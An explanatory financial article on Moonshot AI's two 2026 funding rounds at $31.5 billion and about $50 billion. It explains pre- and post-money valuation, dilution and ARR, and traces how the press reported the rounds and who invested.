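# Moonshot AI's July 2026 double raise at $31.5 billion and up to $50 billion

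## The company, the July reports and how private companies are valued

Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi chatbot and the AI models behind it. On 21 July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Moonshot was about to close a funding round valuing it at $31.5 billion. According to Quartz (2026), which relayed the story, the company would begin talks in August on another round at a valuation of up to $50 billion, its last before listing in Hong Kong. A day later, *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026) cited a person who put the valuation in the first round at $30 billion and also expected the second to open in August.

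### Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023 with other graduates of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Wire China (2025) reported that he had finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in four years, two fewer than is usual in the United States. He had also led the work on XLNet, a method of training language models whose paper has more than 10,000 citations, worked at Google and Meta, and taught at Tsinghua. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after his favourite Pink Floyd album.

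Kimi came out in October 2023 and stood out for the length of text it could take in, up to 200,000 Chinese characters, enough for an entire legal contract. *Moonshot AI*, a profile by the investor-data firm Sacra, says the chatbot had more than 20 million monthly users before DeepSeek, a rival from Hangzhou, drew many of them away. About 9 million remained at the end of 2025. Moonshot spent roughly $100 million on advertising in 2024, then cut that spending and put more effort into reaching customers through other businesses.

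Moonshot earns money mainly from subscriptions and API fees. Individuals and teams pay for subscriptions, which ran from $19 to $199 a month outside China in October 2026. More expensive plans allow more use of the models and more tasks at once. Developers pay by volume for the API, which lets their own software send material to a Kimi model and get output back. Usage is measured in tokens, fragments of text usually shorter than a word. Sacra lists $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million tokens produced for Kimi K3, the model Moonshot released in the week before the July reports. At those prices, a programming job that sends two million tokens and gets 200,000 back costs $9, or less if the model has recently processed some of the same text and can reuse the work.

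Moonshot's recent models, its main product, are open-weight, which means the company publishes the numerical values that each model learned in training. Anyone with enough hardware can download a model for free, adapt it and run it without sending requests to Moonshot. (Many news reports call this "open-source".) Hosting firms such as Fireworks AI and Together AI sell access to Kimi models on their own machines. The K3 licence recovers some of that business for Moonshot. A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose revenue together with its affiliates' exceeds $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Sacra cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their K3-related revenue, and treats that share as an opening position in negotiations.

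### Before and after the money

A private company like Moonshot has no quoted share price, so when it raises money by issuing new shares, it and the investors have to agree on what the existing business is worth. That figure is the pre-money valuation. Adding the cash from the round gives the post-money valuation, and the new investors' stake is their cash divided by the post-money valuation.

In an invented example, a founder owns all nine million shares of a firm. She and an investor agree that it is worth $90 million, or $10 a share. The investor puts in $10 million and receives one million new shares. The firm is now worth $100 million, including the $10 million in cash. The investor owns 10%, and the founder's stake has fallen from 100% to 90%. This drop in an existing holder's percentage is called dilution. By itself, it doesn't reduce the value of her shares, which were worth $90 million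 before the deal and still are.

Suppose a newspaper reports only that the firm has raised $10 million "at a $100 million valuation". If that is post-money, the deal is the one just described. If it is pre-money, the shares cost $11.11 each and the investor gets 9.1%. The difference is small here, but it grows with the amount raised relative to the company's value, and it was large in one of Moonshot's own rounds. Osawa and Liu, reporters at The Information, wrote that the company raised $1 billion in early 2024 at a pre-money valuation of about $1.5 billion. Sacra lists the same round at $2.5 billion, which is also correct because it includes the new cash. A few months later, Moonshot was discussing a pre-money valuation of $3 billion with investors. The share price would have risen by about a fifth, measured from $2.5 billion, because the company already had the $1 billion by then. Measuring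 from $1.5 billion would wrongly suggest that the price had doubled.

Quartz did not say whether its two July figures were pre-money or post-money, and Jiang did not say which the $30 billion was. TechNode (2026) reported that the $31.5 billion and the $50 billion were both pre-money. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of Hong Kong IPO*, published after the first round closed, fits this for the $31.5 billion. It gives a valuation of $31.5 billion before the round, $3.5 billion raised and $35 billion after. The pre-money valuation is nine times the new money, as it was for the invented firm. If all the money bought new shares, the new investors hold a tenth of Moonshot.

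Confusing currencies can mislead readers as badly as leaving "pre" out of "pre-money". *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) uses Singapore dollars in its headline, which suggests a much higher valuation if read as US dollars. The article's text gives the same amount as US$35 billion.

A few more terms recur in reports of the two rounds. A lead investor negotiates the terms and usually takes a large share of the round, as the Chinese delivery company Meituan did in Moonshot's May financing. The other investors mostly accept the price the lead has negotiated. A round is oversubscribed when investors offer more than the company set out to raise. The company can then turn money away, ask for a higher price, or issue more shares at the same price. If the invented firm took $30 million instead of $10 million at the same $90 million pre-money valuation,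 its post-money valuation would be $120 million and the new investors would own a quarter of it. Nobody knows the post-money figure until the company decides how much to accept, which is one reason to quote a round pre-money while it is still open. An initial public offering, or IPO, is the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange, and a pre-IPO round is the last private sale before it. Buyers in a pre-IPO round are betting largely that the public will pay more for the shares some months later.

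Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, projects current income from subscriptions and usage over a full year, most simply by multiplying one month by twelve. By that method, the $300 million ARR that press reports gave for Moonshot in June would correspond to about $25 million in the month. In a fast-growing company, ARR is much higher than the year's actual sales. A firm that takes in $1 million in January and increases that by $1 million every month reaches $12 million in December, for an ARR of $144 million, but its sales for the year are only $78 million. *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) describes ARR as "a gauge of future sales", which holds only if customers stay. Subscribers can cancel, and a developer who pays by the token can switch models without cancelling anything. ARR is also sometimes presented as actual revenue. Sacra's summary box lists 2026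 revenue of $1 billion, but its text makes clear that this is August's income annualised.

### Why a valuation is not a market price

Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, wrote in October that private funding had put Moonshot's "market valuation" at around $50 billion. This was a private valuation rather than one set by a market. A private valuation applies the price that a few buyers paid for a small stake to every share in the company, including the great majority that nobody was selling.

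On a stock exchange, people who think a company is overpriced can sell its shares, which pushes the price down. In a private round they stay out, so the price reflects only the views of those who invest. Bad news would therefore not change Moonshot's valuation until its next round. By contrast, shares in Z.ai, a Chinese competitor that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, fell by almost 30% in trading after K3 came out, Fortune (2026) reported. Moonshot's valuation is still far from arbitrary, because investors who commit hundreds of millions of dollars normally see accounts that the public does not, and they lose money if they misjudge.

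The shares they buy may also differ from everyone else's. A common term in venture deals entitles new investors to their money back before other shareholders receive anything. Suppose the invented firm, valued at $100 million after its round, later sells for $40 million. An investor who paid $10 million for a 10% stake would get the full $10 million back with this protection, instead of $4 million with ordinary shares. Investors can therefore agree to pay more for protected shares than for ordinary ones, so multiplying that price by the total number of shares overstates what the company is worth.

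Rights can differ even among investors in one round. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in June 2026 at a valuation above $50 billion. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, relays The Information's account of the terms. Commercial investors such as Tencent and JD.com accepted shares with no votes and agreed not to sell for five years, while a state investment fund got votes and no such restriction at the same valuation. Quartz, TechNode and Jiang reported nothing in July about the rights attached to Moonshot's shares, so their accounts don't show how much of the $31.5 billion valuation reflected the business and how much reflected the terms.

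### Where the July figures came from

Almost all public information about the two rounds comes from unnamed sources. Bloomberg attributed its figures to people familiar with the matter. Jiang, writing for the South China Morning Post, cited one such person for the $30 billion figure, a closing date in late July or early August, and the August start for the next round. Jiang credited Bloomberg for the $50 billion figure and the expectation that this would be the final private raise.

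Later coverage soon blurred which newsroom had reported what. *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) cited the South China Morning Post as also describing the August round as the last before listing, which makes it look as if a second newsroom had confirmed Bloomberg's information. Quartz, TechNode and the financial news service Benzinga repeated Bloomberg's numbers. Two newsrooms had thus reported the August timing, though they may have spoken to the same person, while the $50 billion figure came from only one, however many sites repeated it. The gap between $30 billion and $31.5 billion probably reflects rounding or an older figure, but neither account explains it.

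Moonshot did not immediately respond to Jiang or Benzinga on 22 July, and a spokesperson did not answer an e-mail when news broke a week later that the round had closed.

Jiang's *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China's AI race intensifies* (2026) reported in June that Moonshot's financial adviser, HF Capital, had posted on the messaging service WeChat a target about 50% above the previous round's $20 billion valuation, and had later removed the details. This is the firmest evidence for the first round's asking price, since an adviser knows what it is asking. It is not evidence for the second round, although Benzinga's *China's Moonshot AI Bets on Kimi K3 Momentum* (2026) tied the deleted post to the $50 billion. HF Capital had removed the details by 8 June, six weeks before Bloomberg's story, so Benzinga most likely conflated two reports.

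Press reports also presented targets as valuations already reached. TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026) appeared on 8 June, when Moonshot had only just begun seeking investors at that price. Unnamed sources also contradicted one another. After a report that Moonshot could apply for its listing in August, a person familiar with the matter called it untrue, according to TechNode's *Insider says report of Moonshot AI filing for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Outsiders could not tell at the time which source was right.

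Evidence of this kind can establish that the talks took place and roughly what price was discussed. The evidence for the first round is somewhat stronger because the adviser's post, the July reports and the closing figures agree closely. For the second round, the July reports show an asking price, but not that any investor agreed to pay it. The reports cannot show what rights the investors received, when the cash arrived or how Moonshot calculated its recurring revenue. The sources' motives are also unknown, and anyone who holds shares in a company or earns a fee from selling them benefits when a high valuation circulates. Audited accounts and a prospectus would settle much of this, but the listing application described in The Information's September article *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* was confidential.

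## How the two rounds were structured

### The first round, June to July

Moonshot began offering shares in the first round before it had closed the previous one. Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) reported on 8 June that the company had held early talks about raising more than $1 billion, and perhaps as much as $2 billion, at a $30 billion valuation. At the time, Moonshot was about to close its Meituan-led round, which valued it at $20 billion including the new cash. Bloomberg counted the new round as Moonshot's third financing in six months and said the money was meant to help it keep pace with Chinese rivals. TechNode, citing a Chinese newspaper, described the $30 billion as pre-money the same day.

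On those terms, Moonshot would have sold a fairly small stake, either 3.2% for $1 billion (1 ÷ 31) or 6.25% for $2 billion (2 ÷ 32).

The price hardly moved over the next six weeks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 17 July. By 20 July it was wrapping up the round at a valuation that might exceed $30 billion, according to the Bloomberg story carried in *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*. Bloomberg put the valuation at $31.5 billion on 21 July, and Dina wrote the next day that the round should close "in the coming days". It had closed by 29 July. *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* reported that Moonshot had raised $3.5 billion, after first seeking $1 billion to $2 billion, and had reached a valuation of $35 billion. The next day, Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion*, put the sum raised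 at "more than" $3.5 billion. No outlet gave the exact closing date.

Between June and the closing, the price rose by 5%, while the amount raised was 75% above the top of the original range. Moonshot met the extra demand mostly by issuing more shares rather than raising the price. Its existing shareholders gave up 10% of the company, compared with at most 6.25% under the June plan. Selling the extra shares at this price is hard to explain if Moonshot cared only about price, since it was about to ask other investors to pay far more.

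### Why $31.5 billion is the pre-money figure

The three closing figures are consistent if the $31.5 billion valuation excludes the new cash, since adding the $3.5 billion raised gives $35 billion. KrASIA labels the $31.5 billion as pre-money, and Wallstreetcn's *Excess Financing of $3.5 Billion* (2026) labels the $35 billion as post-money. Both appeared after the closing, so either outlet could have inferred its label from the other figures. TechNode could not have, because it described the $31.5 billion as the value "before new capital" on 22 July, a week before anyone reported how much Moonshot had raised. The later figures matched that description.

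If the $31.5 billion instead already included the new money, the pre-money valuation would have been $28 billion. That would have been below the June asking price, even though the round had attracted more money than Moonshot sought and K3 had just come out to great excitement. The reported $35 billion would also be unexplained.

The $31.5 billion figure was more likely a pre-money valuation, since adding the $3.5 billion Moonshot actually raised gives $35 billion. It could instead have been the expected post-money valuation, if Moonshot sold shares at $30 billion pre-money and expected to raise $1.5 billion, the middle of its target range. That would explain why Jiang's source gave $30 billion on 22 July when Bloomberg's sources gave $31.5 billion. But $30 billion plus the $3.5 billion raised is $33.5 billion, so to reach $35 billion Moonshot would have had to increase its pre-money valuation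 by exactly $1.5 billion in the last week of the round.

Gordon (2026) wrote on 23 July that the round valued Moonshot at "just over $30 billion", a fair rounding of $31.5 billion. The $31.5 billion in Quartz and Dina is the company's value before the round, and reading it as the value after the round would understate that value by a tenth.

Moonshot's reported $35 billion valuation after the round suggests that the whole $3.5 billion went into the company. In some private rounds, part of the cash buys shares from existing shareholders. Those sales create no new shares and bring the company no money, so they don't add to the post-money valuation. If $500 million had gone to sellers, Moonshot would have been worth $34.5 billion after the round. However, Bloomberg's sources may have simply added $3.5 billion to $31.5 billion without considering whether any of the money went to sellers.

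The round's investors together bought about 10% of the company (3.5 ÷ 35), in addition to anything they owned before. If they invested $3.6 billion, which would fit Lv's "more than", the stake is 10.3%.

### The second round, August to October

By 29 July, slightly ahead of the planned August start, Moonshot was approaching potential backers for the second round, and the valuation had changed from "up to" $50 billion to $50 billion pre-money. Lv also gave a pre-money figure of approximately $50 billion. Wallstreetcn called it a "pre-IPO valuation", which is easily confused with "pre-money". "Pre-IPO" means that the round comes before the listing, but doesn't specify whether the $50 billion includes the investors' cash.

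The second round opened a week after the news that the first had closed. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026), dated 5 August and based on a Chinese business news outlet, called it the "G round", as companies usually letter their rounds in order. Institutions were registering the amounts they intended to invest, but an investor can still reduce the amount or drop out before paying. Moonshot had neither confirmed the round nor disclosed its size.

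According to *Moonshot AI opens pre IPO funding round for US50b valuation*, published the same day by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, participants had to pay before 15 August. A family office, which manages the wealth of one rich family, and an overseas investment institution had each called to ask whether they could get shares.

KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round* gives a later date. Moonshot had told investors who had confirmed their interest that the final closing would be on 27 August. Both dates may be right, since private rounds often close in stages, with the first investors paying early and others joining at the same price until a final closing. The first deadline may also have been delayed. Neither outlet explained the gap, and no report at the end of August confirmed that the final closing had happened.

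In early September The Standard's *Moonshot AI to go public in Hong Kong as early as Q4* still described the round as under way. This is weak evidence of a delay, because the newspaper was repeating earlier coverage as background to a story about the listing. Al Bayan's *50 مليار دولار تقييم «Moonshot AI» الصينية* (2026), an Arabic version of a Bloomberg report, gave firmer evidence of the round's status on 7 October. It said the company planned to list in the first quarter of 2027, after closing a last private round that "raised" its valuation to about $50 billion. The past tense suggests the round had closed by then. Kitson, writing the same day, also treated it as complete.

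Sacra dates the closing to October, but it probably took the month from the press coverage, since the October reports gave no closing date. The closing most likely happened between 27 August, when Moonshot had planned to finish, and 6 October.

No outlet reported how much the second round raised or its post-money valuation, so the share of the company the new investors bought cannot be calculated. If they invested at the full $50 billion valuation Moonshot had asked for, the company would have been worth $51 billion after a $1 billion round, or $55 billion after a $5 billion round.

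The October figure of "about $50 billion" could be a pre-money or post-money valuation. Reporters often use "raised its valuation to" for a post-money figure. In that case, with $2 billion raised, the pre-money valuation would have been $48 billion, slightly less than Moonshot wanted. But Al Bayan and Kitson both give the $50 billion alongside the earlier round's $31.5 billion, which was pre-money. Most likely they were quoting both rounds on the same basis, and the $50 billion was the asking price from the summer. The difference would be small for a round of $1 billion or $2 billion and considerable for one of $5 billion.

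### What the second price did to a first-round stake

Investors bought 10% of Moonshot for $3.5 billion. On the day Bloomberg reported that their round had closed, Moonshot was already seeking a $50 billion pre-money valuation. At that price, the investors' 10% would be worth $5 billion, a paper gain of $1.5 billion, or 43%.

Suppose, for illustration, that Moonshot had 900 million shares before the first round. At a $31.5 billion valuation, each share would be worth $35, and $3.5 billion would buy 100 million new ones. The second round would then price all one billion shares at $50 each. The last column below assumes, also for illustration, that the second round raised $2 billion.

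| | Before the first round | After the first round | After a $2 billion second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $35 | $35 | $50 |
| Shares in existence | 900 million | 1,000 million | 1,040 million |
| Value of the company | $31.5 billion | $35 billion | $52 billion |
| First-round investors' stake | none | 10% | 9.6% |
| Value of that stake | none | $3.5 billion | $5 billion |

The $2 billion buys 40 million new shares, or 3.8% of the company. First-round investors still have their 100 million shares, but the total is now 1,040 million, so their stake shrinks from 10% to 9.6%. That stake is still worth $5 billion, because Moonshot has $2 billion more in the bank and is now valued at $52 billion. If the second round had raised $5 billion, their stake would have fallen to 9.1% but still been worth $5 billion. Their exact percentage is therefore uncertain without the size of the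 round, but their paper gain at that share price is not.

As with Moonshot's 2024 fundraising, comparing the two pre-money figures would overstate the gain. The comparison gives a 59% rise, but that includes the $3.5 billion investors put in.

The gain is on paper because it is based on what somebody else paid for a different and probably smaller block of shares. Nobody is known to have offered $5 billion for the whole 10%. The second-round shares may also carry stronger protection, in which case an earlier share could be worth less than the $50 paid for one of them. No outlet reported the terms.

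The two groups of investors also need different IPO valuations to break even. With 1,040 million shares in existence, the first-round investors need a pre-money valuation of $36.4 billion and the second-round investors need $52 billion. At $45 billion, the first-round investors would be up 24% and the second-round investors down 13%, although they bought within weeks of each other and probably studied much the same business.

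### Why Moonshot raised money twice

The first round's price looks low in hindsight. Moonshot sold 10% of the company for $3.5 billion, but at $50 billion pre-money it would have sold only 6.5% for the same amount. In principle, it could have delayed the round and sold all the shares at the higher price.

One likely obstacle to a higher valuation is that Moonshot and its investors had largely settled the price before K3 was released. Moonshot was seeking a $30 billion valuation on 8 June, released K3 on 17 July, and was finishing the round by 20 July at $31.5 billion, only slightly more. This explanation is an inference, since no outlet reported when the investors agreed to $31.5 billion or that Moonshot considered reopening the price. It is plausible because a last-minute increase could have driven away some investors, just before Moonshot asked many of the same investors for more money.

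The size of the round is harder to explain this way. Bloomberg linked the larger-than-expected $3.5 billion to the momentum from K3, and Lv attributed the enthusiasm largely to Silicon Valley's interest in the model. If they were right, Moonshot accepted a good deal of money at the old price from investors who had already seen what K3 could do. Using the invented share count, the $1.5 billion above the original target bought about 43 million shares at $35, compared with 30 million at $50. Moonshot could have avoided issuing the extra 13 million shares, worth roughly $640 million at the second-round price, by stopping at $2 billion and sending everyone else to the next round.

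The larger commitments may have dated from before the launch. Moonshot may also have preferred guaranteed money in July to a higher valuation that investors had not yet agreed to. It had an immediate use for the cash. TechNode reported that Moonshot stopped selling subscriptions to new consumers on 19 July because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Or it may have wanted particular investors enough to offer them a lower valuation. The reporting doesn't establish the reason, and all three explanations could be partly true.

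A second round let Moonshot seek a valuation that reflected K3. The Standard reported on 5 August that the model had given the company more bargaining power, and TechNode's source said interest had intensified since the launch. Daily sales had also risen at least sixfold, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Moonshot may have split the fundraising in two to use this advantage, but that is an inference. The timing supports it, since the June report mentioned only one round and the plan for another surfaced on 21 July, four days after K3's release. However, Moonshot was preparing its IPO before K3 came out, and companies often sell shares privately shortly before they list, so it may have intended to hold a pre-IPO round all along. In that case, K3 explains the price of the second round better than it explains why the round was held.

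Moonshot's gain from splitting the raise depends on the size of the second round, which is unknown. If we again assume it was $2 billion, Moonshot raised $5.5 billion in total and its pre-June owners kept 86.5% of the company. They would have kept 85.1% if all $5.5 billion had come in at $31.5 billion pre-money, and 90.1% if it had all come in at $50 billion. Splitting the raise recovered only a little over a quarter of the difference between those two outcomes, because most of the money came in at the lower price. A larger second round would have improved the result.

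Waiting to raise all the money at $50 billion would also have been risky. Nobody had agreed to that price in July, and enthusiasm for a new model can fade quickly. Sacra notes that newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have since surpassed K3's benchmark results. Moonshot would have looked foolish if it had turned down $3.5 billion in July and then found investors less interested in September.

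Limited capital could have been another reason to avoid a single very large round. Bamboo Works' *Moonshot aims for meteoric valuation* points out that restrictions on Western investment leave Chinese AI companies dependent on a smaller pool of domestic capital. This may have made it harder to raise $5 billion or more at once. But it can't have severely constrained the first round, which raised well over its target.

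Moonshot's corporate restructuring may also explain the August start. The company was trying to finish unwinding its offshore structure before then, which, Quartz reported, would make it easier to raise money within mainland China. Waiting could therefore have brought in mainland investors who found the old arrangement awkward. No outlet stated that Moonshot timed the second round for this purpose, so the connection is partly inferred. Finishing the unwinding was not a strict condition for the round, if it was a condition at all. KrASIA could not confirm from company records that the work had finished when the round was under way, and Moonshot was still completing it in mid-November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Sacra.

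KrASIA reports that investors in the second round wanted to buy shares privately before the listing and expected to be able to trade them more easily afterwards. This explains why Moonshot could find investors willing to consider a $50 billion valuation so soon after it sold shares at $31.5 billion, but not why it held two rounds, since one larger round would also have given them shares before the listing.

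### Could a buyer simply wait for the IPO?

An investor who thought $50 billion was too much in August could wait for Moonshot to list, which it hoped to do within months. By then they could read a prospectus with audited accounts, buy at a price that many more investors had assessed, and sell the next day. They would also know whether the customers who arrived with K3 had stayed. Second-round investors gave up these advantages, so they had to believe that the shares would be more expensive or unobtainable if they waited.

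Some evidence suggests that shares in Chinese AI listings are hard to get. Z.ai raised HK$4.35 billion ($559 million) in its January IPO, and its competitor MiniMax raised HK$4.80 billion the next day. Bamboo Works reports that retail investors applied for more than 1,000 times the shares available to them in each offering, a ratio at which the average applicant gets only a tiny fraction of the shares they requested.

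But retail demand is a poor guide for the buyers in a round like Moonshot's. Funds and family offices normally apply through a separate part of an IPO, where the company and its banks allocate the shares and large investors have a much better chance of getting them. Moonshot's offering would also be five to nine times the size of Z.ai's. The Standard gave a target of about $3 billion, and Al Bayan gave one of up to $5 billion. Scarcity gives small investors a stronger reason to buy early, but they could not join the private round.

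Liquidity is also a weaker attraction than it sounds, because early shareholders commonly agree to a lock-up, which bars them from selling for some time after a listing. Z.ai listed in January 2026, and its lock-up runs until January 2027. If Moonshot's private investors faced a similar lock-up after a listing in the first quarter of 2027, those who bought in August 2026 could not sell until early 2028. People who bought in the IPO could generally sell on the first day. No outlet reported Moonshot's lock-up terms, so the length here is a guess based on Z.ai.

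The listing could also be delayed. In *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, Ruberry (2026) linked the company's interest in a second exchange to its need for cash and to a congested queue of IPOs in Hong Kong. By October the listing, once thought possible in 2026, was expected in the first quarter of 2027. A delay ties up existing investors' money for longer, while those still waiting to buy lose only the chance to profit if the value rises in the meantime.

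The same uncertainty gave Moonshot a good reason to sell shares privately, because money that arrived in August or September didn't depend on the queue, the regulators or stock market conditions in early 2027. KrASIA raised the possibility that Hong Kong investors might pay less for AI companies as more of them listed, and that the end of Z.ai's lock-up in January could bring a wave of selling. Both risks gave Moonshot a reason to sell at a $50 billion valuation while it could, but they also gave buyers a reason to wait.

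The second round is easier to justify for Moonshot than for its investors. Some investors may have had reasons outsiders can't see, such as better legal protection than IPO buyers get or early access to the accounts. Any who didn't were betting that the IPO price would exceed what they had paid by enough to make up for the risk and the wait.

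## Who invested

Press reports name only one investor in the July round, China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the government set up in 2025. KrASIA wrote, without giving a source, that the fund "was said to be among the lead investors". Bloomberg's story on the closing, reprinted as *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*, named no investors.

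Park (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s $3.5 Billion Round Tripled Its Valuation in Six Months*, went further, writing that the fund had "anchored" the round. But Forkast, which published the article, credits its work to "minds" and appears to use AI to write it. The article also describes the fund as still negotiating to join DeepSeek's first outside round, which had closed in mid-June. Because the article is poor corroboration, the only evidence for the fund's role in July is one unsourced sentence in KrASIA. The claim is plausible, because the fund had just invested in DeepSeek, but neither Moonshot nor the fund is known to have confirmed it.

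### The National AI fund

The fund won approval on 17 January 2025 with registered capital of 60.06 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *China unveils AI driven investment firm*. That was about $8.2 billion at the time and nearly $9 billion at July 2026 exchange rates. Ma and Tan (2025) wrote in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* that the industry and finance ministries had established it jointly.

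The fund is legally a partnership in which one party supplies the money and another chooses the investments. According to zhangxinyue (2025), Guozhi Investment manages the fund, which has a 13-year investment horizon. Nearly all the money, 60 billion yuan, came from the third phase of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state chip investor known as the Big Fund. That phase has 344 billion yuan from 19 state stakeholders, including the Finance Ministry and six large state-owned banks, according to TMTPost's *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift*. This chain of ownership may explain why some reports in May and June named the Big Fund as the expected leader of DeepSeek's round, while later ones named the AI fund as the state investor.

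Moonshot, at $31.5 billion, is an odd investment for a fund meant to back small, early-stage companies. The Star (2025) reported that an industry ministry official described the fund's purpose as early-stage investment, and zhangxinyue quotes the slogan "invest early, invest small". But this isn't a strong reason to doubt KrASIA's report, since DeepSeek was worth even more when the fund invested in it.

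No report gives the size of the fund's stake in Moonshot, and lead investors have bought different shares of the company's earlier rounds. Meituan's venture arm led the May round with just over $200 million out of $2 billion, or about 10%, according to The Next Web (2026). IDG Capital led the December 2025 round with $150 million out of $500 million, or 30%, according to TechNode (2025). If the AI fund's share of the July round was in that range, the fund invested between $350 million and $1.05 billion and owns 1% to 3% of Moonshot. With several lead investors, its share could also be smaller. Buying the entire round would have given it 10% of Moonshot and used about two fifths of its capital.

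The fund's rights are just as unclear. No report mentions it getting a board seat or a veto over important decisions, either of which can give a small shareholder a good deal of influence. The reports also don't say whether its shares carry the same votes as other investors' shares.

### No named buyers in the second round

The coverage from August to October names no investors in the second round. The family office and the overseas institution that asked about shares in August remain anonymous, and neither is known to have bought any.

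凤凰网科技's *月之暗面Kimi启动Pre-IPO融资，估值达500亿美元* (2026), from the technology desk of a Chinese news portal, reports that only institutions managing at least $500 million could go directly on Moonshot's shareholder register. The Standard gives the same threshold. Smaller investors would presumably have to pool their money in a vehicle that appears on the register under one name, so even a full list of shareholders might not identify everyone who paid for the shares.

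The Chinese report also estimates that the round would raise nearly $6 billion, but this assumes that Moonshot would sell the customary 10% or so of its shares. The report may not be fully reliable, because it cites a "prospectus" for Moonshot's 2025 profit when the company had not published one.

Articles that list Moonshot's backers next to the $50 billion price don't necessarily show that those backers were buying. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026), published while the round was still open, names Alibaba, Tencent, IDG and the venture firm HSG, also called HongShan, as Moonshot investors but doesn't connect any of them with the new round. Dina called Tencent, Meituan and state-linked funds "existing backers" in July, which is not evidence that they bought again.

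### Who already owned shares

KrASIA has the fullest list of shareholders but doesn't include when they joined, though other reports give some of the dates. Osawa and Liu, in *Tencent, Alibaba Place Bets on Startups Racing to Become China’s OpenAI*, reported on Tencent while it was still negotiating. Yicai Global (2026) and Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, covered the state-backed investors that appeared in May. *超额融资35亿美元，月之暗面逼近500亿估值*, from the financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), lists one more participant in the May round.

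| Investor | Earliest dated evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Led the $1 billion round of February 2024 | The Next Web |
| Tencent | In talks in 2024; a shareholder by December 2025 | Osawa and Liu; TechNode |
| Wang Huiwen, co-founder of Meituan | A shareholder by December 2025 | TechNode |
| IDG Capital | Led the December 2025 round | TechNode |
| Xiaohongshu, a social media company | A shareholder before the May 2026 round | Cheng |
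| Meituan, through its venture arm | Led the May 2026 round | The Next Web |
| China Mobile; CPE, a private equity firm | Joined the May 2026 round | The Next Web; China Money Network |
| Tsinghua Capital | Joined the May 2026 round | 华尔街见闻 |
| Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund | On the shareholder list by 19 May 2026 | Yicai Global |
| A fund under Shanghai Guosheng Group | A new shareholder by 21 May 2026 | Cheng |
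| HongShan, 5Y Capital, Capital Today, Gaorong Ventures, YF Capital | Shareholders by the end of July 2026; entry undated | KrASIA |
| Andon Health; 37 Interactive Entertainment, a games company | Shareholders by the end of July 2026; entry undated | KrASIA |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | Reportedly a lead investor in July 2026 | KrASIA |

Each investor had joined by the date given, but some may have invested earlier. The dates for the Beijing and Shanghai funds are the least certain, because the reports are based on the funds' appearance among the shareholders, not on an account of their investment. Moonshot was moving its ownership from an offshore company to a mainland one that spring, so an existing investor could have appeared on the mainland register for the first time. Still, the timing suggests that both funds bought in the May round.

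Park claims that state-backed investors anchored a $700 million round in January. The other accounts of Moonshot's shareholders don't mention this, and Park's article is too unreliable to establish it on its own.

### What the different shareholders may want

Osawa and Liu linked Alibaba's and Tencent's support for AI start-ups to the two companies' large cloud businesses. A company that trains models spends much of its money on computing, so a cloud provider that invests in it may get some of that money back as sales. Alibaba also develops models that compete with Kimi, so a stake in Moonshot gives it something to gain if its own models fall behind.

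Neither company backed only Moonshot. Tencent also bought a stake in DeepSeek in June. Meituan's reasons are harder to guess because none of the reports explains why a delivery company led the May round. It may want an AI agent that can order meals and book services, or it may have expected the shares to rise.

The venture firms, including IDG, HongShan and 5Y, have a simpler aim. They invest other people's money through funds with a limited life, so they eventually have to turn their shares into cash. A listing would let them do that, and a high price in the last private round helps set expectations for the listing. They have more reason than Alibaba or Tencent to care about when Moonshot lists, because an internet company can keep benefiting from a business relationship without selling any shares.

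The state-backed shareholders include China Mobile, a telecoms operator with a large cloud network of its own, and city investment funds from Beijing and Shanghai. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Cheng that a partnership with China Mobile could put Kimi's agents into telecom services, giving Moonshot access to hundreds of millions of users and a steadier supply of computing. Moonshot was still short of computing in July, two months after China Mobile invested, so any such help had either not arrived or not been enough. City funds commonly hope to attract jobs and suppliers as well as earn a return, but neither Beijing's nor Shanghai's has publicly explained this investment.

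State money also reaches Moonshot through a fund managed by the venture firm IDG. *全明星股东阵营！国家队集中入股，Kimi目标估值飙升至超3300亿* (2026), a post on the Sina portal, reports that this Shenzhen fund owned 11.76% of Moonshot in July. The national social security fund, which invests to help pay for future pensions, supplied 29.37% of the Shenzhen fund's money, and an investment fund owned by the city of Shenzhen supplied 22.03%. That works out to an indirect interest of about 6% in Moonshot for the two state investors.

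That 6% is a rough figure. IDG's $150 million bought only about 3.5% of Moonshot in December, so a holding of 11.76% means either that IDG had bought shares at other times or that the mainland register did not yet match actual ownership. Still, this is the largest state interest in Moonshot with a reported size, and a commercial manager runs it. The same post lists another social security fund, focused on the Yangtze River Delta, as a new shareholder, which may be the Shanghai Guosheng fund under its formal name.

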